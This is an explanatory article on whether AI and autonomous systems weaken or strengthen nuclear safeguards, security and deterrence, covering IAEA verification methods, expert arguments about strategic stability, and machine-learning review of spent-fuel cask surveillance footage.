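# Do AI and autonomous systems weaken or strengthen nuclear safeguards, security and deterrence?

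## What do safeguards, nuclear security and strategic stability protect against?

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons start from the same materials. Most power reactors run on uranium containing a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Uranium with a far higher share can be used in a bomb, and running reactors produce plutonium, the other main weapon material. Governments have built separate arrangements against the resulting dangers. Safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, and some regional bodies use to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Nuclear security is the protection of material and plants against theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Strategic stability exists between nuclear-armed rivals when neither sees a gain in striking first or a pressing need to build more weapons.

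Artificial intelligence, commercial satellite images, networked sensors and robots are now entering all of this work. IAEA inspectors already use software to sort camera footage, while strategists worry that similar software could help an opponent find missile launchers. A tool that reduces one of these dangers may well increase another, so it is important to distinguish between them.

### The treaty and its inspectors

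The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It counts China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to get them. Every other member promises never to make or acquire them and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, the treaty recognises a right to civil nuclear energy and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

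The non-proliferation bargain is lopsided. *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards* (Kim, 2024) notes that some non-nuclear states see its design as unfair. The slow pace of disarmament has reinforced that view. Any new inspection tool that applies mainly to those states is therefore a political matter as well as a technical one.

Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities in the country, whether or not the government has declared it. The five nuclear-weapon states offer lists of civil plants that the IAEA may choose to inspect. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, the IAEA inspects only the items named in their agreements.

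Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors look for diversion, which is the removal of declared material from peaceful use. They also look for secret production at declared plants, and for undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022).

### A batch of uranium under safeguards

Most safeguards procedures do not apply to uranium ore, but begin once the uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel manufacture. By then the state must have given the IAEA design information about the plant that will receive the uranium, covering its layout, how material flows through it and where the operator measures that material. A national authority keeps accounts of the material and reports every change to the IAEA.

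The IAEA checks those accounts much as an auditor would. For each area of a plant and each accounting period it works out the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

At a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the measured amount of nuclear material almost never matches the records exactly. Some uranium sticks to pipes and filters, and every instrument has some error. A small discrepancy may therefore be harmless, or it may be a sign that someone is stealing a little at a time. Statisticians at the IAEA have to judge which is more likely, and a state that wanted to cheat would try to take amounts small enough to fall within the normal error.

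Accounting gets easier once the operator has sealed the uranium into fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers. But a state could defeat a simple count by substituting dummy assemblies or borrowing real ones from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors can also measure the radiation from an assembly on the spot, or send samples of loose material to a laboratory.

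The fuel then spends some years in a reactor, more years in a cooling pond, and perhaps decades in a dry storage cask. Inspectors cannot stay with it all that time, so between visits they rely on containment and surveillance, the seals, cameras and sensors that show whether anyone has moved the material. The aim is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that material already verified is still there and unaltered. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, the record has a gap and inspectors may have to measure the material again, which is slow and expensive when spent fuel is inside a closed cask.

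At IAEA headquarters, a team for each state compares the state's declarations with inspection results, laboratory analyses, satellite images, trade data and other open sources. The IAEA reports a conclusion about the state once a year. This conclusion provides what the IAEA calls credible assurance, rather than certainty. The IAEA also counts deterrence among its purposes, because a government that expects early discovery may decide not to try.

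### How much, how soon and how surely

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA sets thresholds called significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which one could not rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it is measured by uranium-235 content: 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium, which is 20 per cent or more uranium-235, and 75 kilograms in uranium below 20 per cent. These figures allow for losses in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, which is the minimum needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction.

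Detection also has to come in time to matter. The IAEA estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into metal weapon components:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of the same materials | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
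| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the other parts of the weapon are ready and that the state has tested its processes, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Based on these estimates, inspectors check separated plutonium far more often than fresh power-reactor fuel. The IAEA now also estimates how long a particular state would need to complete a whole route to weapon material, including the time to build any secret plants it would need. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency groups these routes by whether they would take two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more, and gives the short ones more attention.

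Detection probability is the chance that a check will reveal a diversion if one has happened. One example in the glossary is a check of fresh fuel with a 50 per cent probability of finding a gross defect, such as a missing or dummy item. Suppose a store holds 100 assemblies, and a state must replace five of them with dummies to gain one significant quantity. An inspector who tests 13 at random has about an even chance of hitting at least one dummy. For a 90 per cent chance the inspector must test 37. With *N* items of which *r* are false, the number to test is roughly

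*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*r*))

where β is the accepted risk of missing all of them.

If each inspection has an even chance of detecting the dummies, and they stay in place through four independent inspections, the state's chance of escaping detection every time falls to about 6 per cent. This calculation assumes that whoever examines a dummy recognises it. If a person or a program sometimes passes a dummy as genuine, the real probability of detection is lower than the formula gives, so a faster check is worth having only if it does not miss too many dummies.

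### Iraq and the search for what nobody declared

Safeguards work best on material that a state has declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors with a United Nations mandate found that Iraq, an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors had been checking declared material for years without finding any sign of the programme.

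The IAEA already had the legal duty to make sure that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material, but it lacked the information and access to find material that a government had not declared. Until 1992, states had to send preliminary design information on a new plant 180 days before nuclear material went in. That year, the IAEA's governing board asked states to send it as soon as the government decided to build the plant or authorised construction.

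In 1993 the IAEA began a wider reform, Programme 93+2, to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could take some of the new measures under its existing powers, but others needed fresh consent from states, which they give by adopting a protocol based on the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that does so must tell the agency about more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to exports of specialised equipment, and let inspectors into more places. Inspectors can also collect environmental samples, often dust wiped from surfaces, in which a laboratory may find particles from undeclared nuclear work.

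With both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. The EU (2026) noted in a statement to the agency's board that for 2025 the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states, was still evaluating 63 others, and could draw no conclusion about some of the material that Iran had previously declared.

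The broader conclusion differs from a balanced account because inspectors can count fuel assemblies but cannot prove by counting that no hidden plant exists. The conclusion means that analysts reviewed all the information available to them and found no indication of one. Its value depends on how much they could see and how well they searched, which is why satellite images and software for sifting documents have become so attractive to the agency.

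### The work and the money

In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications covering 191 states, according to figures it presented at its safeguards symposium in November 2026 (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). Inspectors checked more than 24,000 seals and took nearly 1,000 samples. The agency also kept nearly 1,400 cameras in service at nuclear sites and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

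In 2024, the IAEA carried out just over 3,000 verifications across more than 1,300 plants and other locations, an average of a little more than two each. Cameras cover the rest of the year. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei's *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* describes them as running around the clock, which for 1,400 cameras comes to a combined total of about 12 million hours a year. People or software must review what they record.

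The agency's funding is not keeping pace with its workload. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives nuclear verification €171.4 million for 2026, or 39 per cent of the regular operating budget of €436.1 million. The secretariat had proposed a budget that kept up with inflation, but member states held it to the 2025 figure, 3.8 per cent a year less than proposed. They did so although the agency already had a record amount of material and number of facilities to cover.

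Trained people are scarce too. The IAEA reported that between July 2024 and June 2025, 11 new inspectors finished the six-month introductory course and another 11 started it. The safeguards department also owns equipment that cost more than €259 million, and it expects replacement costs to exceed its usual funding from the late 2020s. These shortages of staff and money largely explain why the agency wants machines to do more of the routine review. They are also a reason for caution, because an organisation short of staff may struggle to spare people to check the machines.

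### Who the adversary is

Safeguards and nuclear security can use similar equipment to protect against different threats. A spent-fuel store may have two cameras pointing at the same door, one belonging to the IAEA and the other to the guards. The IAEA's camera is there in case the state itself removes the fuel, while the guards' camera is there in case an outsider, or an employee with a pass, removes it without the state's knowledge.

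Governments are responsible for nuclear security and have good reason to keep guard routines and weak points secret. Under safeguards, outsiders examine the government itself, which has to open its plants to them. The IAEA advises states on security and helps those that ask, but it does not guard their plants. Nuclear safety is a third field, which deals with accidents. Kim's examples of machine learning cover all three: planning fuel-loading patterns for safer reactors, tracing seized material for security, and recognizing uranium containers in images for safeguards.

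### Why fear of a first strike matters

Deterrence between nuclear-armed states has no inspectorate to uphold it and rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) describes strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Between crises, stability also depends on whether either side feels it must build more weapons to stay safe.

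A state whose warheads become easier to destroy has a reason to fire early in a crisis and to build more warheads in quieter times. Suppose it has 200. If an opponent could destroy half of them in a surprise attack, the 100 left would be enough to ruin the attacker. If better tracking lets the opponent destroy 95 per cent, only ten survive, and missile defences might stop some of those. In a crisis, the weaker side's leaders then have a reason to fire before they lose the chance, and the opponent, knowing this, has a reason to strike first. In quieter times, the weaker side would need 2,000 warheads to be sure of 100 survivors again, unless it made its launchers harder to find. No treaty has capped such a build-up by the United States and Russia since New START expired in February 2026.

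Specialists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces counterforce. Its targets can include nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as well as weapons. NC3 consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders to the forces. A state needs it for deterrence because a submarine that survives an attack does not deter an opponent if it cannot receive orders.

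This can happen even if the attacker's new technology doesn't work as advertised. Leaders who believe it might work may plan to launch on warning of an attack, or authorize commanders in advance to fire. Trinkunas and Lin list both among the likely reactions. Both make retaliation more certain but leave less time and fewer people to catch a false alarm.

### Four kinds of tool

People often use "AI" for everything from a timer to a chatbot. The IAEA's own equipment shows why the differences matter.

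Automation means that a machine carries out a set procedure. In remote data transmission, for example, cameras and radiation sensors in a plant send their data to the agency's offices, so inspectors need not travel to collect them. The system does not have to learn. It can fail if a link breaks or someone tampers with the data.

The IAEA has authorised machine-learning software, which learns a task from examples, to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, and has validated it for one in Japan. The software saves inspectors a good deal of viewing time, but it can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false positive) or miss a real problem (a false negative). Kim explains that developers who tune a system to reduce one kind of error, such as missed diversions, will get more of the other. The choice of which error to reduce has diplomatic consequences.

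A large language model is a form of machine learning that produces text by predicting what comes next. The safeguards department has a chatbot built on one, which runs offline on the agency's own computers and helps with administrative work. Such a model can write a fluent answer that is wrong, which raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

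Autonomy is the ability of a system to carry out a task without human input at each step. The agency's Robotized Cherenkov Viewing Device floats across a spent-fuel pond and photographs the faint blue glow the fuel produces in water. It is partly autonomous and reduces the time inspectors spend near the radiation. AI and autonomy can overlap, and Australian developers have written computer-vision software to help the same robot find its way. A missile that steers itself to a target also has autonomy, whether or not it uses machine learning.

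### What counts as making things worse

"Destabilising" is strictly a deterrence term, but people also apply it to inspection and security. "Resilience" is the ability of an arrangement to keep working, or recover, after error, deception, attack or loss of access. Both terms mean something different in each of the three fields.

| Arrangement | A tool destabilises it by | Resilience means that |
|---|---|---|
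| Safeguards | making diversion or a secret programme easier to hide, or inspectors' findings less reliable | inspectors can rebuild a sound picture after a camera failure, a false record or a period without access |
| Nuclear security | improving an intruder's or insider's chances | guards can still detect, delay and stop an attack when a sensor or network fails |
| Deterrence | giving a leader reason to strike first or build more weapons | enough forces and communications survive for leaders to check a warning and still be able to retaliate |

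A satellite that is good at detecting vehicles and new buildings can help the IAEA find an undeclared enrichment plant. A rival's military might use the same ability to find the mobile missiles a state relies on for retaliation. But satellites also give leaders warning of an attack and more time to understand it, as Trinkunas and Lin note, so they can either strengthen or weaken deterrence.

Remote monitoring has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In Ukraine, where the war has kept inspectors away from some material, the IAEA's unattended cameras, sensors and seals have helped it maintain continuity of knowledge. But a nuclear plant's security staff must also defend any data link to the outside.

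## Why do experts disagree about the effect of new technologies?

Many of the experts who expect the new technologies to do harm study deterrence between nuclear-armed states, while many who expect benefits work on inspections. Both groups can be partly right, because the same tool may help an inspector and an attacker. But deterrence specialists also disagree with each other about the same satellites, drones and programs, and some think the effect depends on which country has them.

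### The case for expecting instability

Pessimists argue that deterrence rests on second-strike capability. They think AI, together with better sensors and more accurate conventional weapons, weakens each side's confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike. In their view, a government that loses that confidence will put its forces on higher alert or plan to fire early, which makes a crisis more likely to end in nuclear war.

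James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, goes further and argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Johnson, 2020) sets out what a threat needs to deter. Both sides have to act rationally. The side under threat has to believe that its opponent is able and willing to carry the threat out, understand what would trigger it, and trust that complying will keep it safe. Johnson thinks machines will be bad at the exchange of signals this requires. A program designed to win battles might treat an attempt to de-escalate as preparation for an attack. If both sides use such programs, each has to interpret the other's machines as well as its leaders.

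This shows that deterrence could become harder to manage, but not that the old theory has stopped working. Johnson also expects humans to keep making strategic decisions for the foreseeable future, with machines in a supporting role. In that case, human leaders will still be the ones making threats and feeling afraid. Much of Johnson's explanation of why AI is dangerous also comes from the Cold War theorist Thomas Schelling, who described how each side may think of striking first because it suspects that the other is about to.

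Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear strategy specialist in New Delhi, makes a narrower case that keeps the old theory. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, describes four pathways to instability:

1. Better intelligence and targeting make a state doubt that its nuclear forces would survive an attack.
2. Hacking, codebreaking and faked videos make leaders doubt their command systems or the information they receive.
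3. Faster analysis and targeting speed up a conflict, leaving less time for diplomacy.
4. Leaders overrate AI. If they overrate a rival's, they may strike early for fear of losing their deterrent, and if they overrate their own, they may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

The codebreaking in the second pathway would come from quantum computers, a separate technology from AI. Sethi accepts that quicker analysis might give leaders more time to think, but worries that it would also speed up the fighting. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave both sides time to reach a political settlement. The fourth pathway does not depend on the technology working.

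Trinkunas and Lin identify another reason a state might strike first. In the past, a state generally had to use nuclear weapons to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces, and could expect nuclear retaliation. If conventional missiles, drones or cyberattacks could do similar damage, an attacker might gamble that the victim would hesitate to be the first to use nuclear weapons. They also point out that these technologies are spreading to more countries, while the classic theory was about two, and that leaders under time pressure tend to rely on mental shortcuts. They describe the contributors to their essay collection as "collectively pessimistic" about the short to medium term.

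Sethi nevertheless thinks that the foundation of deterrence will hold, because no attacker can be certain of destroying everything. This is compatible with the four pathways, since the same uncertainty affects the two sides differently. Suppose both believe that a surprise attack would have a 70 per cent chance of destroying all of the weaker side's launchers. The remaining 30 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation should be more than enough to deter the stronger side. But the weaker side, facing a 70 per cent chance of losing its deterrent if attacked, may keep its missiles ready to fire within minutes. That would make a panicked attack more likely, even though a planned one would remain unlikely.

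How soon any of this could happen depends partly on how quickly armed forces adopt the tools. Johnson calls widespread adoption close to "a foregone certainty" and builds the article on that assumption, but admits that the debate is largely speculative because nobody has seen AI at work in a real nuclear crisis. If adoption is slow, better targeting and faster operations will matter less for now. Exaggerated fears could still do damage, since a government can fear a rival's AI before the rival deploys it.

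The war in Ukraine offers a little evidence against the gloomiest forecasts. Trinkunas and Lin note that cyberattacks, satellite intelligence and precision weapons have all played a large part in the war without so far contributing to nuclear escalation, though one war is a small sample.

### The case for expecting resilience

Safeguards officials start from their workload. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, quotes Massimo Aparo, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, as saying that "our workload will only keep growing" as more countries turn to nuclear power. The work is also changing. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists small reactors, floating reactors and ship propulsion among the areas where the agency most needs outside help. Some of these reactors will move, so an inspector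 cannot simply return to the same building the next year.

Member states have held down the agency's budget, so it can either check less thoroughly or give more of the work to machines. It has started a programme called SGAi to find uses for AI, and it wants more robots, more unattended sensors and more data sent directly from plants to its offices. It wants these partly to save money and partly because sensors can keep working in places too radioactive or dangerous for people.

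The officials make modest claims for AI itself, and want it to equip inspectors better rather than reduce their number. In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna. Its summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, reports that AI already helps staff review camera footage and find relevant public documents. It also concludes that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors" or recommend safeguards conclusions, and warns that AI could help with enrichment and reprocessing, the most sensitive steps in producing nuclear material.

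This argument shows that people cannot keep up with the work, but not that machines can do it. Machines also need access. A state has to let the agency install a camera and must then keep its power and data link on. Satellites do not need the state's permission, but a photograph of a roof reveals little about what is underneath.

Machines also need accurate data, or at least a way to detect false data. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) states that bad data produce bad output, and that people can recognise bad output only if they can compare it with something they know to be true. In safeguards, they often compare it with a measurement that an inspector has made on site. Software may allow the IAEA to make fewer visits, but if visits stop altogether, the IAEA loses its best way of checking the software. This danger is real. In a June 2026 statement to the IAEA's board,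 the director general described the harm that the conflict in Iran and the Gulf had done to safeguards.

Some deterrence writers are hopeful too, for a different reason. They think bad information and haste could easily start a nuclear war, so anything that gives leaders better information sooner should make one less likely. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) argues that AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient if governments use it properly. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, agrees that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent escalation, but only if people understand the risks better than they do now.

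In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, proposes that military planners use AI to predict how an opponent would react to an attack, while humans go on making the decisions. In Peters's made-up example, the United States is considering destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance that China responds with large conventional attacks, a 20 per cent chance that it does nothing, a 10 per cent chance that it uses a nuclear weapon against Guam and a 2 per cent chance that it uses one against Hawaii. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, likewise predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation.

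A president would badly want to know whether that 10 per cent was right. Weather forecasters can check their 10 per cent forecasts by counting how often it rained, but nobody can do this for nuclear retaliation, because it has never happened. Peters may be right that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts an adversary's behaviour better than humans can, but for the decisions that matter most there is no obvious way to find out whether it does.

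Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, objects more broadly that a number of hopeful proposals, including more reliable threat detection and simulations to prepare leaders for a crisis, all depend on conditions that rivals seldom have, such as transparent algorithms and mutual trust. States also mean different things by deterrence. Russia's version includes military and non-military pressure in peacetime as well as in war, so software that reflects Western assumptions might misread a Russian signal. Johnson similarly argues that intelligence calms a rivalry only if both sides have equal access to it and trust it.

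Some proposals don't need the rival's trust. If a country reduces false alarms in its warning system, both sides are safer even if they share nothing. Arms control monitoring, however, needs cooperation. Surveillance of the other side's launchers is the hardest case, because the knowledge that reassures one government alarms the other.

Technology may also help the side that is hiding. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that a state could protect its mobile missiles by feeding false information to an opponent's surveillance systems, much as protesters in Hong Kong dazzled cameras with lasers in 2019. An attacker who suspected this would have less confidence in a first strike. But the same deception would weaken safeguards, since a state that can fool a rival's satellite may also be able to fool the IAEA's analysts.

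### The case that it depends

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thinks that both the pessimists and the optimists have a plausible case, and that there is too little evidence to choose between them. He looks instead at why a government would take risks with AI. Leaders generally want to keep control of their nuclear weapons, and armed forces want equipment that works. Automating a decision to fire would give up some control and reliability in exchange for speed. A government that is sure its forces would survive an attack has little reason to make that exchange, but one that expects to lose them in the first few minutes might. Horowitz therefore predicts that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

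Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan will feel the temptation most. Johnson made a similar prediction in 2020 and added China as a possibility. As counterevidence, Horowitz notes that senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear roles. In 2016 the general in charge of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles said he wanted a crew on board the new B-21 bomber.

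Russia fits this pattern less well. It has announced an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, Poseidon, and Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in such weapons to its conventional weakness compared with the United States. That weakness gives Russia a reason to rely more on nuclear weapons, which is different from doubting that they would survive.

Horowitz also expects the danger to change over time. People often trust a new technology too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, and they come to trust it about as much as it deserves only with experience. Both mistakes could be serious in missile warning. An officer who trusts the machine too much might accept its false alarm, while one who trusts it too little might ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. The same kind of software could therefore make war more likely in one decade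 and less likely in the next.

Lin argues that the risk also depends on a country's weapons. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so their owner may plan to launch them on warning, before the incoming warheads arrive. A false warning from AI could then start a nuclear war. A country without such missiles would have less need to launch on warning, and could wait to see whether the attack was real.

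#### Can anyone test this before a crisis?

Horowitz calls the link between insecurity and risky automation an empirical question that the coming years should help to answer. The link will be difficult to test in peacetime because governments have good reason to hide doubts about their own deterrent, and Lin points out that the public does not know specifically how any country uses AI in nuclear command. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Horowitz lists several other influences on their choices. For example, a dictator who fears a coup may prefer machines to soldiers, however safe the missiles are from attack. With so few cases, almost any pattern would fit at least one of these explanations.

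Public decisions offer a partial test. Researchers could decide in advance which uses of AI count as dangerous, and then see which countries build uncrewed nuclear weapons or move towards launch on warning. For example, if Johnson is right that China may feel insecure, it ought to be tempted by automation. Yet in November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is only slight evidence against the hypothesis, because China gave up little by making the statement and nobody can verify it.

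A more serious problem is that Horowitz is talking about confidence that a state has independently of AI. If AI makes submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, as Sethi fears, states that are confident today may not stay that way. Sethi's first pathway would then lead to the outcome Horowitz predicts, because better tracking would make states insecure and insecure states would automate. Horowitz's hypothesis is therefore reassuring only if tracking does not become good enough to undermine states' confidence.

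#### How slowly do armed forces change?

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania that Horowitz directs, is proposing new agreements on AI and nuclear risk, with particular attention to what China and the United States might accept. In 2026 it made a related argument, that such an agreement would stay relevant for years rather than months, even though AI may seem to change too fast for diplomats to keep up. The centre's reason is that armed forces gain an advantage from a new technology only once they have fitted it into their training, doctrine and routines, which is a slower process.

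Nuclear command looks like a good example. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force has more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, which it is unlikely to replace quickly. But the same article predicts that AI will enter such systems over the next decade. That is slow by the standards of the AI industry, but it leaves rivals little time to negotiate and carry out an agreement.

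Organisations can also change quickly when they have to. Trinkunas and Lin describe Ukraine's wartime progress with long-range and naval drones as strikingly fast. Drones are much easier to introduce than a new nuclear warning system, but a nuclear-armed state that was losing a war might cut corners to introduce one quickly. Even if one side adopts a technology slowly, the other may still prepare for the worst.

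If Perry World House is right, the benefits of AI will be slow to arrive as well. Like militaries, the IAEA has to test its tools and train its staff, and machine learning has so far been used to review surveillance images from only a handful of plants.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement about deterrence is over whether an attacker could track mobile missiles and submarines well enough to destroy nearly all of them at once. Sethi and Johnson take the possibility seriously. Horowitz is more doubtful, partly because a launcher can move while the attacker is relaying the launcher's position and sending a weapon.

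Experts also disagree about whether AI would make nuclear use by mistake more or less likely. Pessimists expect hurried officers to accept a machine's false alarms, while optimists expect better software to catch them. With no real case to study, both have to rely heavily on experiments and war games.

In safeguards, the main questions are how often software misses a real diversion of nuclear material, and how much sensors and satellites can still show once inspectors have lost access. It is also unclear whether AI will help a state hide a weapons programme faster than it helps others find it, a question David Allison and Stephen Herzog examined in 2025. A similar question arises at nuclear plants, where AI could help both intruders and guards.

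Finally, experts disagree about whether international agreements can help. Lin considers acceptable international limits on military AI very unlikely, because an inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and a cheat could disguise the code. Perry World House thinks that AI and nuclear weapons may be one of the more promising subjects for new agreements. These views are easier to reconcile if the agreements cover conduct, such as keeping humans in charge of launch decisions, rather than software. Sethi accepts that nobody could verify such promises but thinks they would reduce the risk anyway, even if each country made them on its own. Nobody knows whether governments would keep them in a crisis.

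## Does AI help inspectors detect the diversion of nuclear material?

AI already saves inspectors a good deal of time. It is less clear whether AI makes them more likely to catch a state removing declared material, because published results reveal little about how often the software misses important events. Most of the evidence comes from camera footage, where inspectors have gone furthest in using machine learning at working plants.

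### A month of pictures

Safeguards cameras usually take still pictures at set intervals. The interval has to be short enough that nobody could move a heavy container and restore the scene between two pictures. A camera that takes one picture every five minutes would take more than 8,600 in a 30-day month, and a large plant has many cameras. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) reports that inspectors at some plants need several working days to review one month of footage.

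Many of those pictures show ordinary work unrelated to safeguards. The inspector looks for a movement that does not fit the operator's declaration, such as a cask (a thick-walled container for spent fuel) leaving the cooling pond in a week when the operator reported no transfer.

For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed surveillance footage with a program called GARS. Among other things, it compared successive pictures and flagged any that differed enough. But a worker walking past or a lamp going out also changes a picture, so this method raises many false alarms. Cui, Gastelum and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection* that inspectors still relied heavily on their own eyes, which was slow and prone to error. The inspectors they surveyed said footage of cask transfers was among the most time-consuming to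 review. One transfer can take up to two weeks, and the cask passes several cameras among cranes, workers and other containers.

The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's safeguards inspectorate, have since built a successor to GARS. It plays the pictures from several cameras in sync, so an inspector can follow an object from one view to the next. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reported that inspectors who tried it expected it to cut review time significantly. They expected this before the program included any machine learning, so AI should not get credit for all the time inspectors have saved since.

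The machine-learning method uses a neural network to find the casks themselves. People draw a box around every cask in a set of training pictures, and the network adjusts its internal settings until its boxes match theirs. It then draws boxes around whatever resembles a cask in new pictures and gives each box a confidence score. The review software flags the high-scoring pictures as events. An inspector opens each event, compares it with the operator's declaration and the readings from other sensors, and decides whether it needs an explanation. The network can't distinguish a legitimate transfer from a diversion, so the inspector has to do that.

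Training a network from scratch can take thousands of labelled images, and plant operators are reluctant to share images of their buildings. Cui and colleagues therefore started with a network already trained to recognise everyday things such as cars and dogs. Its early stages detect edges and simple shapes, which look much the same everywhere, so the team only had to retrain the later stages.

### What 92.9 per cent means

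Cui's team worked at Brookhaven and Sandia, two American national laboratories, with drums and other containers in place of real casks. Using about 650 labelled pictures, their software scored about 80 per cent at a waste-packaging building. They trained and tested their model of spent-fuel transfers on the same pictures, so that test shows that the software runs but not that it would recognise anything new.

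The IAEA then joined the two laboratories in a trial that used pictures from real nuclear facilities. The team labelled 2,384 pictures of spent-fuel casks, taken by 23 cameras at five facilities. Thomas and colleagues trained the network on about 1,900 of them and tested it on another 475 chosen at random. Its mean average precision was 92.9 per cent.

Mean average precision combines two simpler measures:

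precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all the casks that are really there

Suppose the test pictures contain 100 casks. If the software accepts only boxes with very high confidence scores, it might mark 70 objects, of which 69 are casks. Its precision is 99 per cent, but its recall is 69 per cent. With a lower threshold, it might mark 110 objects, of which 95 are casks, for a precision of 86 per cent and a recall of 95 per cent. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. Mean average precision is the average of this figure over different kinds of object, if there are several.

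A score of 92.9 per cent therefore does not mean that the software finds 92.9 per cent of the casks. An inspectorate has to choose one threshold, and two programs with the same score can miss very different numbers of casks at that threshold. The score also gives no extra weight to a missed cask, although a false alarm takes up only a minute or two of an inspector's time and a miss could leave a diversion undetected. An IAEA working group made this point in 2021, saying that developers need to penalise false negatives (Sokolov, 2021, *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*).

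The test pictures were chosen at random from the same collection as the training pictures, so the network was probably seeing familiar rooms from familiar angles. It scored nearly as well after training on fewer pictures, which is encouraging for plants where images are scarce but may also be a sign that the test was fairly easy. Testing the network at a sixth plant would better show how well it performs somewhere new.

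A score for single pictures can make the software look worse than it is. A cask on its way to storage appears in many pictures, and the software only has to spot it in one of them to alert the inspector. If the software missed the cask in one picture out of ten, and the errors were independent, the chance of missing it in five pictures in a row would be one in 100,000. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the software might miss a cask in every picture if its colour is unfamiliar or a crane partly hides it.

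Later work therefore moved from detecting objects to detecting activities. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) had some early success with a second type of network, which uses short video clips to detect when a cask enters or leaves a pool. They also proposed running the software on remotely collected pictures as soon as these reached headquarters, so that inspectors would not have to wait for results.

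### Casks at Canadian-designed reactors

The IAEA first used this software operationally for CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. Most power reactors shut down to refuel, and inspectors can seal the reactor vessel between shutdowns, but a CANDU reactor gets new fuel almost every day. Permanent instruments therefore monitor the fuel leaving the core and count the bundles as they enter the storage pond (*Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors*, 2009). Years later, the operator moves the fuel from the pond to dry storage, and reviewing footage of these transfers is a particularly heavy burden on inspectors.

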